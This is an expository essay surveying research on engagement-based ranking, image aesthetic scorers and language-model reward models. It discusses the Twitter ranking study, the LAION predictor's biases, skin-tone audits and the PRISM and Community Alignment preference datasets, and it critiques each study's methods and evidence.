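Likes matter to a platform mainly because they help it decide what to show people next. Twitter's ranking model in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it or spend at least two minutes on it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined what this kind of ranking selected.

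Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including which emotions its author expressed, whether it attacked a political out-group and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the algorithm from people's choices about whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, both sets will contain anger, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the ranking.

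The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the newest-first list varied:

| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
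| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, and labels from the language model GPT-4 gave broadly similar results for the content of the tweets. In Twitter's own experiments, the ranking had made people spend more time on the platform. Yet readers said they wanted its selection only slightly more than the newest tweets, and wanted its political selection less (last two rows).

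The participants were paid online workers, younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated each tweet individually instead of scrolling past most of them, as users typically do. The algorithm also has some influence on the newest-first list, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the same 20 or so tweets. They scored a tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These timelines contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because they had fewer tweets by the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's timelines.

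So asking people what they want did not remove group feeling from the data. A recommender trained on these answers could show people less hostility overall but more tweets from their own side. Milli and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, partly because about half of the available tweets had come from the engagement ranking. With more tweets to choose from, readers might have welcomed civil ones from their opponents.

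### Group identity or provocation

Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's model selected, so their results don't show whether it had learned who belonged to which political group. A model that had learned only that angry political tweets get replies could have produced much of what they found. If a Democrat mostly follows other Democrats, the angry political tweets available to her are mostly attacks on Republicans. Promoting anger alone would fill her timeline with hostility towards her out-group, even if the model had no information about anyone's party. The hostility measure also included attacks on the reader's own side, so it could rise even if the model didn't distinguish between the two sides.

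The timelines built from stated wishes also support this explanation. The algorithm showed people more tweets from the other side, and more attacks on their own side, than they would have chosen. One would expect this from a model that had learned what provokes a response, but not from one that had learned to give each group its own views.

Still, whether a tweet provokes someone often depends on their politics. A Democrat may share an attack on Republicans because she agrees with it, and reply to an attack on Democrats because she is furious. A model that predicted both actions well for each user would probably have to represent political sides in some form, if only as patterns in the users' vectors. That would be association in the sense used earlier. Twitter could have checked for it by giving the model two invented users whose histories differed only in their politics and comparing its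 predictions for the same hostile tweet.

Even a clear difference would leave the users' motives unknown. In February 2023 likes, replies and reposts were all public. Someone who replied to an attack on her party may have been angry, or may have wanted her followers to see her defend it. The model had to predict the reply, which either motive could have produced.

### Music played for a profile

A record of what people actually play or watch isn't always more honest than their likes, which are deliberate gestures, because the record may itself be public. Last.fm, the site that supplied the listening data in the study of connected listeners described earlier, automatically published what its users listened to.

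Silfverberg, Liikkanen and Lampinen (2011), in *I'll press play, but I won't listen*, studied how users managed these profiles. Users tended to change what they listened to, even though they could have kept embarrassing songs off the record. According to the university's press release, *Research finds music choices change when published* (2011), the study covered twelve young Finns, which is enough to show that the behaviour exists but not how common it is.

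If people often play songs for others to see, a recommender trained on public play histories would overestimate how much they would want to hear those songs if nobody could find out. More careful logging would not solve this, because the songs really did play. Some of the similarity between connected Last.fm users might also come from playing songs for show, since people who follow each other can see what the other plays.

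Uski (2015), who previously published as Silfverberg, developed these ideas further in *Profile Work for Authenticity*. She argues that a profile addresses several social circles at once and that people manage all their activity on it to stay consistent over time. Both points complicate the symbolic term in the two-part utility. The audience *a* may be a mixture of friends, relatives and future employers, who would each draw different conclusions from a song. The song's symbolic value may also depend on what the profile already contains. For example, a sentimental ballad could look odd on a profile with 400 death metal tracks.

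### Liked artists and streamed artists

If people perform for their profiles, what they display might differ from what they consume in private. The French streaming service Deezer records both. Users' likes of songs and artists are public by default, while their listening logs are not public. *Depict or Discern?* (Matrosova, Moussallam and colleagues, 2024) compared the likes and listening logs of at least 50,000 users over a year.

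The researchers wanted to know which artists identify a person. For each user, they looked for a "fingerprint", the smallest set of artists that nobody else in the data had in full. Finding the true minimum takes too much computation, so their program approximated it by picking the user's least popular artist, discarding everyone who didn't have that artist, and repeating until no one else was left. Fingerprints averaged 1.9 artists when based on likes and 1.4 when based on a year of streams. Only about 1% of the artists appeared in both of a user's fingerprints.

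This isn't evidence of a gap between public and private taste, because the method selects for rarity and people stream far more artists than they like. Suppose a user has liked ten artists and streamed those ten and 290 others. Her rarest liked artist might be a local band with 40 fans, and her rarest streamed artist a Latvian choir that came on once in a playlist. Her two fingerprints would have nothing in common, even if all her likes were sincere.

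The interface also affects what people mark as liked. Users can like a song with one tap while it plays, but must visit an artist's page to like the artist. In a larger sample of a million users, half had liked ten artists or fewer. Someone who hasn't liked an artist may therefore be avoiding the extra effort just as easily as hiding a taste they are ashamed of.

Matrosova and colleagues' data include users with both public and private profiles, so they could support a better test of motives, though that was not the study's aim. If likes are partly for show, the artists people like should differ more from the ones they play when others can see the likes. People who choose privacy may differ in other ways, so this comparison would still be weaker evidence than a change imposed on everyone, like the one at X.

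### Skipping a video to change the feed

People sometimes act to influence a platform's recommendations, even when no other person can see what they do. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Researchers usually distinguish explicit feedback, such as pressing "Not interested", from implicit feedback, such as watching or skipping, which they assume is unintentional. Many of the users' actions fitted neither description. They clicked on posts to see more like them, or skipped quickly past a video so that the platform would stop showing similar ones. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback.

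They give the example of a design student who finds that her feed has become repetitive and starts skipping cat videos, which she usually enjoys, in the hope of seeing something different. Suppose watching the next cat video is worth 1 to her and skipping it is worth 0, but she expects skipping to improve tomorrow's feed by 2. She skips it, and the recommender records that she preferred not to watch a cat video, though her taste for them hasn't changed and she isn't trying to impress anyone.

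The two-part utility does not include this motive. A third term could represent the effect a person expects her choice to have on future recommendations, but it would raise the same identification problem as the symbolic term. The interviews can't show how often people try to influence their recommendations or whether it works. Li and colleagues studied what users believed about the algorithms, and those beliefs may be wrong.

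X has encouraged its users to think this way. In its message announcing private likes, quoted by Dawn, X told them that "Liking more posts will make your 'For You' feed better", referring to the timeline of recommended posts. By hiding likes from other people and advertising their effect on recommendations, X may have made some likes less of a public statement and more of an instruction to its algorithm. If a fall in likes meant as public statements roughly offset a rise in likes meant as instructions, the total number of likes would not show either change.

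Users can also steer an algorithm to help a group. Li and colleagues cite research on TikTok users who adjusted what they followed and shared, partly to match their feeds to their identities and partly to change what other people saw, because they believed the platform was suppressing marginalised groups. A user might share a video she finds dull so that more strangers see it, and TikTok could not easily distinguish her from someone who loved it.

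## Image scorers trained on ratings of beauty

An image scorer is a reward model for pictures, and it usually gives a picture the same score whoever is looking at it. A recommender trained on likes on X or plays on Last.fm can learn that two people want different things from the same post or song, because each like or play is linked to a particular user. Developers of image generators use image scores to select training data, compare systems and steer a generator towards pictures that score well. Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures selected with a widely used scorer called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor.

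### Contest voters and AI enthusiasts

Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, founded the non-profit LAION in 2021 to create open datasets and models. His predictor of beauty ratings uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as vectors in a shared space. The predictor computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a picture's vector to predict its rating from 1 to 10.

LAION applied the predictor to LAION-5B, its collection of 5.86 billion captioned pictures from the web, and published the pictures that passed various thresholds. About 1.2 billion pictures with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 of those, or roughly one in 1,900, scored at least 6.5. Many researchers treat 6.5 as the minimum score for a high-quality picture.

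Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings behind the predictor through code, data repositories and an unlisted video by Schuhmann. They came from three collections:

| Collection | Pictures | Source of the pictures | Raters | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | DPChallenge, an English-language photography contest site | Members of the site, 2002 to 2012 | 210 |
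| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | AI image generators | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | LAION-5B | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

In the second collection, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings. Schuhmann said in the video that he had chosen the model's design by looking at its results, and had weighted the three collections equally because that suited his own taste. His taste guided how he put the predictor together, but 60% of the training pictures were labelled with the average rating of about 200 contest voters. Taylor and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that he designed the predictor to the taste of one white Western man.

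Averaging also removed information that a model of group taste would need. If half the voters give a photograph 9 and the other half give it 3, the predictor learns to output 6, just as it does for a photograph that everyone rates 6. The AVA paper reported that the photographs voters disagreed about tended to be unconventional. If the two halves were, say, wedding photographers and art students, their separate ratings would have shown which group the photograph appealed to.

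Three newer scorers learn from people's choices among AI-generated pictures and also take account of the prompt, the text that a user gives the generator. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous web app users, who typed prompts and picked the result they preferred. For HPSv2, annotators ranked pictures from ten generators, putting image quality ahead of fit to the prompt. ImageReward's annotators rated each picture's fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the pictures overall. None of these scorers takes information about the viewer as an input.

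### Cortès above Picasso

To find out what the LAION predictor rewards, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 pictures from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 of them reached 6.5. The table shows some of the departments:

| Department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
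| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", because nearly all the highest-scoring works were by Western or Japanese artists. But the median for European sculpture and decorative arts was about the same as for the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and the median for Greek and Roman art was the lowest of all, so the medians don't simply separate Western art from the rest. Many of these departments hold mostly three-dimensional objects, and the predictor gives higher scores to flat pictures, which Taylor and colleagues acknowledge may partly explain the results. Comparing paintings only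 with other paintings would be a fairer test of cultural bias. Whatever the reason for the low scores, a developer who kept only pictures scoring above 6.5 would discard everything in the last four departments.

The audit also covered 81,444 pictures from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art:

| Artist or style | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
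| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 168 |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 5.22 | 0 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |
| Abstract expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard were French painters of city scenes. Cityscapes had the highest median score of any subject type, and 539 of the 4,602 reached 6.5. If all the high-scoring pictures by the two painters count as cityscapes, they make up 70% of those 539. Only about 4% of the remaining cityscapes reached 6.5, roughly the same as for landscapes. The predictor therefore seems to give high scores for something particular to these two painters' work, not just for streets and buildings.

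Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of pictures scoring above and below 6.5 in the LAION dataset. Captions mentioning women, Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were more common above the threshold than chance would predict, while those mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less common. Of the captions above the threshold, 15,706 contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay" and 20 contained "lesbian".

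These figures show what the filter keeps, but they are weaker evidence of what affects the predictor's scores. More than half of the top set came from 25 websites, including several where photographers and artists show or sell their work. The word "woman" may often appear in captions for studio portraits, and "gay" in captions for news photographs of marches. The predictor could then score the portraits higher because of their lighting, without responding to the subjects' gender or sexuality.

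### Taste, prestige or photorealism

The WikiArt scores may show that the predictor learned to treat its raters' taste as quality, and did not learn which artists the art world esteems. Taylor and colleagues did not measure prestige, so this is an inference, but the training data make it plausible. Raters scored mostly contest photographs and AI-generated pictures, and nobody asked them how important an artist was. Bourdieu's surveys suggest that raters with different schooling might have produced different scores.

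CLIP links pictures to captions, so its vector for a well-known Picasso may reflect the artist's name. The predictor's input may therefore have included some information about prestige, but training would have given that information little weight if the raters' scores didn't depend on fame.

The comparison of Cortès with Picasso is still weak evidence, because they painted in such different styles. Katsushika Hokusai, who is famous, had 32 pictures scoring above 6.5, more than any other artist in the museum's collection. A better test would compare famous and little-known artists who painted similar subjects in similar styles.

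Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism. Photographs make up at least 60% of its training pictures, and abstract art scores poorly. But a pure measure of photorealism should score realist paintings higher than impressionist ones, and their median scores are almost equal. It should also give low scores to Japanese woodblock prints, which have outlines and flat areas of colour, yet they make up 60 of the museum's 177 top pictures. Photographs should score highest, but only 0.2% of the museum's photographs reached 6.5, compared with 1.5% of its European paintings. Some photographs may have lost points for being old or colourless.

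It is more accurate to say that the predictor gives high scores to flat pictures of recognisable places and people. Raters' taste could still explain this, since many people like such pictures. In an experiment in *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023), participants preferred representational paintings to abstract ones, whether they thought a person or an AI had made them.

Training a second predictor on museum curators' ratings of the same pictures would help separate the explanations. If that predictor also scored Cortès far above Picasso, the cause would probably be CLIP or the choice of training pictures. If the order reversed, the original raters' taste would be the better explanation.

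### Lighter and darker versions of one face

Comparing different pictures always leaves room for explanations of this kind, because the pictures differ in many ways at once. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) instead altered one feature within each picture. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces by 5, 10 and 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale, leaving the other pixels almost unchanged. Xu then scored all 1,470 pictures, including the originals, with the LAION predictor, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward.

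Scores from the LAION predictor and PickScore fell whether the skin in a picture became lighter or darker. Xu calls this a "fidelity preference", meaning that the unaltered picture scores highest. If the scorers simply favoured lighter skin, their scores would have risen as the skin became lighter. The LAION predictor also showed a slight tilt towards lighter skin, less than half the size of the penalty for altering the picture.

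The word "fidelity" can mislead here, because a scorer takes one picture at a time and has no original to compare it with. Its score can only reflect features of the altered picture itself, such as a face that looks too pale for the light in the room.

Xu also ran a placebo test that applied the same shift in lightness to everything except the skin. The penalty was 0.81 times as large as before for the LAION predictor (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.19) and 1.22 times as large for PickScore (0.91 to 1.62). Xu concludes that the penalty is not specific to skin.

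This placebo can't rule out that a scorer is sensitive only to the contrast between face and background, because making the background 10 points lighter changes that contrast as much as making the face 10 points darker. Two further placebos, which rotated the colours of the whole picture or blurred it, are more informative. The LAION predictor penalised both, and its penalty for blurring was about six times its penalty for changing the skin. PickScore penalised the colour change but rewarded strong blurring, and ImageReward rewarded the colour change. HPSv2 penalised none of the alterations. Xu therefore uses the term "fidelity preference" only for the LAION predictor and PickScore.

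Xu had also run the main test on 54 faces generated by SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. There the LAION predictor's scores rose as the skin became darker and fell as it became lighter. To see how such a tilt might affect a product, Xu simulated a common practice in which a developer generates several pictures and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows how far choosing the best of four moved skin tone compared with choosing at random, in degrees on a scale that dermatologists use:

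| Scorer | Generated faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 26.1° darker | No reliable shift |
| HPSv2 | 14.3° darker | 4.3° lighter |
| PickScore | 5.2° darker | 3.2° darker |
| ImageReward | No reliable shift | No reliable shift |

An auditor who tested only generated faces would have reported that the LAION predictor strongly favours dark skin. Xu attributes this to differences in composition and lighting that SDXL introduces when it draws people with different skin tones. That could explain differences between pictures, but dark skin also scored higher when Xu altered the skin within a single generated picture and left the composition alone, so something else must have contributed. Perhaps the generated faces were too brightly lit, and darkening improved them. The 54 faces also came from only three scenes and three random starting points, so a quirk in a few of them could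 have strongly affected the result.

Choosing by HPSv2 shifted the skin tone of real faces by 4.3 degrees. Xu calls the scorer practically insensitive to skin lightness because its scores changed by thousandths of a point or less, but scorers use different scales, so a small change in score can still reflect a meaningful bias. HPSv2 was also the only scorer whose response differed reliably between population groups, although with about 30 photographs in each group, Xu could have missed differences in the other scorers.

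Xu sees the results as support for Taylor and colleagues' view that the LAION predictor measures photorealism. The results are consistent with that view, but a penalty for unnatural-looking edits does not explain why paintings by Cortès outscore a museum's photographs.

### Matched pictures of different people

An audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, seems to contradict Xu's conclusion. The audit used sets of pictures that differed mainly in the apparent race or gender of the person shown. On average, HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained an unflattering word such as "dishonest".

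When a prompt named an occupation, pictures of women also tended to score higher relative to pictures of men if women made up a larger share of that occupation's American workforce. This is association in the sense used earlier, since the scorers had learned which groups go with which jobs. It could come from raters' preferences, or from CLIP's training data having more captions that paired "pilot" with pictures of men. Neither would show that anybody wanted to own or display a picture of a male pilot.

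The researchers then tested what happens when a scorer guides a generator. They searched for random starting points from which a generator would draw, for example, a Black female doctor when the prompt mentioned only a doctor. They then adjusted each starting point over 100 steps to raise the picture's score. A program classified the person's apparent race before and after the adjustment by comparing the picture with photographs of people who had reported their own race. Of the people first classified as non-White, 89% were classified as White after adjustment with HPSv2, and 76% with ImageReward.

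The scorers' influence explains the shift towards White people better than random drift does. A generator that draws White doctors by default might drift back towards them after any disturbance. To test this, Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the score instead of raising it, and non-White people mostly stayed non-White.

Optimising for PickScore instead raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The LAION predictor produced a similar gap with one of the generators, which gives some reason to think that its many captions about women are not due to good lighting alone.

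Xu's experiment shifted the lightness of people's skin by 15 points but did not change their hair or facial features, so it tested something narrower than the "demographic preference" that the paper's title denies. Xu says the results neither confirm nor refute the rankings by race. Both studies could be right. ImageReward's scores did not reliably change with skin lightness in Xu's photographs, but it ranked White people highest in the matched pictures. It may respond to other features associated with apparent race.

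The two studies disagree about method. Abdel Magid and colleagues decided against classifying people by skin tone because estimates of it depended heavily on lighting and ignored features such as hair texture. Xu argues that skin lightness can be tested in isolation if only the skin's pixels change. Xu's results also raise a doubt about the matched pictures, which were synthetic and sometimes differed in details such as earrings or background. If a strong tilt on generated faces can disappear on real ones, the rankings by race need checking on real photographs too. This objection applies less to the optimisation results, because developers optimise generated pictures.

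Taylor and colleagues found that images with captions mentioning Asian people were more likely to score above the LAION predictor's threshold than images with captions mentioning Europeans. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked Asian faces last, but the two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different scorers and captions seldom mention that someone is White.

### The same picture with a different author

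Pixels can reveal a good deal about who is in a picture, but they are a poor guide to who made it. Bellaiche and colleagues tested how much authorship matters by showing 149 people 30 paintings, all generated by AI. For each participant, they randomly labelled about half the paintings as made by a human and the rest as made by AI. Participants rated each painting from 1 to 5 on four questions:

| Question | Advantage of the "human" label (standard deviations) |
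|---|---|
| How much do you like it? | 0.17 |
| How beautiful is it? | 0.22 |
| How profound or meaningful is it? | 0.47 |
| How much money would it be worth? | 0.61 |

The paintings were the same under both labels, so differences in the paintings cannot explain these results. But each participant saw both labels and had to confirm the label for every painting, which may have prompted them to compare human art with AI art.

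*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found that a label's effect can depend on which other labels people see. When participants saw both AI and human labels, the AI label lowered ratings on every question, including how colourful a picture was. When separate groups saw different labels, the AI label still lowered estimates of price and of the artist's skill, but hardly affected judgements of colour or complexity. In another experiment, people rated a painting labelled as human-made more highly if the painting before it had an AI label than if it had a human label.

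A scorer given only the pixels must give the picture the same score in all these situations, just as the model of the jacket choices made one prediction for every audience. The LAION predictor's training data have a related problem. Voters on DPChallenge were rating other people's photographs, while the volunteers who rated the second collection knew its pictures were AI-generated. The ratings therefore can't separate any effect of authorship from the effect of visual differences between contest photographs and the output of early image generators. The predictor could have learned to score photograph-like pictures higher partly because raters gave credit to photographers.

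Hiding the author's identity from raters would not fully solve this, because raters may still guess whether a human or an AI made a picture. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was made by a human or an AI, and were asked to name a favourite. Respondents judged their favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 55% of the time. The gap was similar for human and AI pictures. People may enjoy a picture more when they think a human made it, or they may conclude that a human made a picture because they enjoy it. Since respondents chose their favourites after judging all the pictures, some may also have wanted their answers to be consistent.

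Even among the respondents most negative about AI art, 47% of favourites were AI-made, and many of these respondents believed a human had made the picture they chose. If a picture service learned from their ratings and later began to label AI pictures, some of its best-rated pictures might lose their appeal even though the pictures had not changed.

Someone may value the effort behind a painting even if nobody will ever know she owns it, so caring about who made a picture is not the same as having a symbolic preference. The label experiments did not vary who else admired a picture or who would see the participant choose it. A rater who gives a Cortès street scene 8 and a Warhol soup can 5 might still hang the Warhol where her guests will see it, but a scorer trained on her ratings would learn only the scores.

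## Reward models for language models and the groups they represent

People often use text in front of others, as in cover letters, wedding speeches and posts. A language model's reward model learns from judgements of such text, so one might expect it to pick up a good deal of symbolic preference. Whether it does depends partly on what its raters were doing when they judged the text.

### A slider, four answers and £9 an hour

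In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, to provide judgements for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They paid the workers £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. Participants first answered questions about their backgrounds, described their values in their own words, and rated how much they cared about qualities such as creativity and factual accuracy in a chatbot.

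The participant then held six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were about something that reflected her values, and two were about something controversial in her community. She typed an opening message, and up to four language models, from a pool of 21, answered it. She rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to her. The conversation continued with the model she had rated highest, which now offered two answers at each turn. Afterwards she rated possible reasons for her choice and wrote feedback. Across all participants, the study collected 68,371 rated answers.

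To train a reward model on these ratings, a developer would usually convert them into pairs. If one answer scored 80 and another 60, the training data would show that the first was preferred, but not by how much.

### Judging text that nobody else will see

One can argue that the symbolic term in such ratings is close to zero, so they measure functional value. A PRISM participant doesn't display her chosen answer publicly, and her friends never learn which one she picked. She doesn't see other participants' ratings either, so she can't follow the crowd as Hogg and Lerman's workers did. Kirk and colleagues also told the language models to keep their answers to 50 words, so few could have served her as a speech or a cover letter.

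That seems right for a recipe, but less so for a conversation about abortion. Freer and colleagues' experiment and Schneider's both suggested that some symbolic motives persist in private. For instance, a woman who thinks of herself as a feminist may give a low rating to an answer that hedges on abortion because a high rating would feel disloyal. PRISM participants also had an audience of sorts, since they had just described their values to the researchers.

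A rater can also judge symbolic value on someone else's behalf. Suppose the prompt asks for a toast to give at a golf club dinner. A rater who has never been inside a golf club will still prefer the toast she thinks the members would like. Her rating then includes a guess about a hypothetical audience. A reward model can learn from such guesses, but their accuracy depends on how well the raters know the audience.

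If the argument is right and the ratings are nearly free of symbolic motives, the reward model will be wrong about text that people publish. Suppose a user has two drafts of a post announcing her new job, one plain and one full of industry jargon. Raters prefer the plain draft by 0.5, so they choose it 62% of the time. The user agrees with them about the writing, but she wants people in her industry to see her as an insider, which makes the jargon worth an extra 1.5 to her. She would pick the plain draft only 27% of the time, while the reward model predicts 62%. The model fitted to public choices of jackets had the opposite problem, since it couldn't predict what people would choose in private.

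### Turning scores into opinions

PRISM links each rating to a participant's profile, so researchers can check whose preferences a reward model's scores match. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, made this comparison for seven openly available models: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM and three from OpenAssistant, a chatbot project run by LAION. All seven date from 2023, and Yang ran most of the tests in 2024, so the results describe fairly old systems.

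A reward model outputs scores, so Yang had to convert them into opinions. For a survey question with three possible answers, "good", "neither" and "bad", the program gives the reward model the question with each answer in turn and gets back three scores, say 2, 1 and 0. It then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The answers get shares of 67%, 24% and 9%.

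Now suppose that 50%, 30% and 20% of a group gave these answers. Yang's measure for ordered answers works out how much of one set of shares would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to produce the other. In this case the distance is 0.275 steps. The largest possible distance with three answers is 2, so

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{0.275}{2} = 0.86$$

and Yang averages this figure over all the questions. For answers without a natural order, such as the chatbot answers in PRISM, Yang uses a different distance, but a perfect match still scores 1 and a complete mismatch 0.

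Alignment with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the largest OpenAssistant model. This range may reflect the size of the models' scores more than anyone's opinions. Doubling the scores in the example to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the answers in the same order but raises the top answer's share to 87% and lowers the alignment from 0.86 to 0.72. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, don't compare the size of score gaps across models because each reward model defines its own scale.

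Yang focuses more on which groups each model matches best. On OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American opinion surveys, the seven models ranked 60 demographic groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Their rankings were very similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but almost uncorrelated for citizens and non-citizens (0.05). The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

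Yang regards the shared ranking as a sign of consistent bias, but it could instead arise because the reward models give all the answers similar scores. The answers' shares would then be nearly even, and the models would best match groups whose own answers are evenly spread. People with extreme views probably give more lopsided answers, so they would rank low with every such model. Comparing each group's answers with those of a program that gives every answer the same probability would show how much of the ranking this explains.

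The ranking was also less consistent on PRISM, where the correlations for individual attributes ranged from 0.08 to 0.66. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the figures for different groups are based on different questions. Kirk and colleagues found, for example, that older people were more likely to discuss elections and travel. A model could match older participants better because it handles travel questions well.

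Yang also tried to steer the models towards particular groups by adding a line to the prompt. One version was a short biography ("I was born as a female"), another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third gave a survey question about group membership and its answer. These additions changed alignment only slightly, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the target group better without them.

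### Agreeing with a group and sounding like it

Even if the prompts had made a model's scores match a group's opinions perfectly, the model might still be unable to identify which statements mark a speaker as a member. That also depends on what people outside the group say.

A reward model scores well on Yang's measure of alignment if it favours what is typical of a group, but an identity signal has to be distinctive to the group. If two political parties are the same size and 70% of each party's members want lower bus fares, a text that supports lower fares agrees with most members of either party but doesn't show which one the writer belongs to. If 5% of one party's members repeat a slogan and only 0.1% of the other's do, someone who repeats it is 98% likely to belong to the first party, so the slogan is a very strong identity signal. Yet a model that gave the slogan a high score would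 be poorly aligned with that party by Yang's measure, because 95% of its members don't use it.

Like purchase records, opinion surveys also leave out whether members want others to recognise them.

### What a newer audit found

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models and examined five in detail, which they chose for their ranking on a leading benchmark and their popularity with developers. The five date from about 2024, so they are newer than Yang's models but not the latest.

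One test of reward models uses StereoSet, a collection of short contexts that can each continue with a stereotype or its opposite. The leading reward models preferred the continuation that went against the stereotype for race and religion, but the stereotypical one for gender and occupation. These tendencies can cancel out in an overall score. A model would look neutral if it avoided stereotypes in 60% of pairs about race and followed them in 60% of an equal number of pairs about jobs. Models that ranked higher on the benchmark tended to avoid racial stereotypes more often (a correlation of 0.56), but not gender stereotypes (−0.37).

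These reward models therefore distinguish traits that fit a group's stereotype from traits that don't, which is association in the sense used earlier. Abdel Magid and colleagues found something similar for gender and occupation in image scorers. The StereoSet results show that a model can reward such associations in one area and penalise them in another. For instance, a model that scores a pious Muslim character below a secular one may still have learned the link between Muslims and piety well. Safety training may have concentrated on race and religion, although the audit wasn't designed to test this.

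The audit also gives a reason to repeat Yang's steering experiment on newer models. In one task, a reward model has to give the higher score to the more pleasant of two situations. INF-ORM-70B, which had the highest benchmark score of the five models, did so only 42% of the time with the standard wording, but 69% of the time when Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to explicitly request a pleasant situation. Specifying the text's purpose in the prompt can therefore change these models' scores considerably. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test whether specifying the reader also changes them.

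### Choices that let people disagree

A reward model shared across users averages out their opposing tastes, as the LAION predictor did with its contest voters. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones.

Scoring answers separately for each user helps only if the data show how users differ, which requires asking them to choose between answers that differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a project led from Meta, that the answers offered often don't differ. They first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to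 reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People's choices varied widely within every country.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular reasoning and individual autonomy. When a model produced four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of these sets contained one that reflected traditional values. A grieving person who would like an answer that mentions her faith can't show that preference by choosing among four secular answers. Instructing a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

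Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build a new dataset, Community Alignment, which differs from PRISM in several ways:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons by the median rater | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts |
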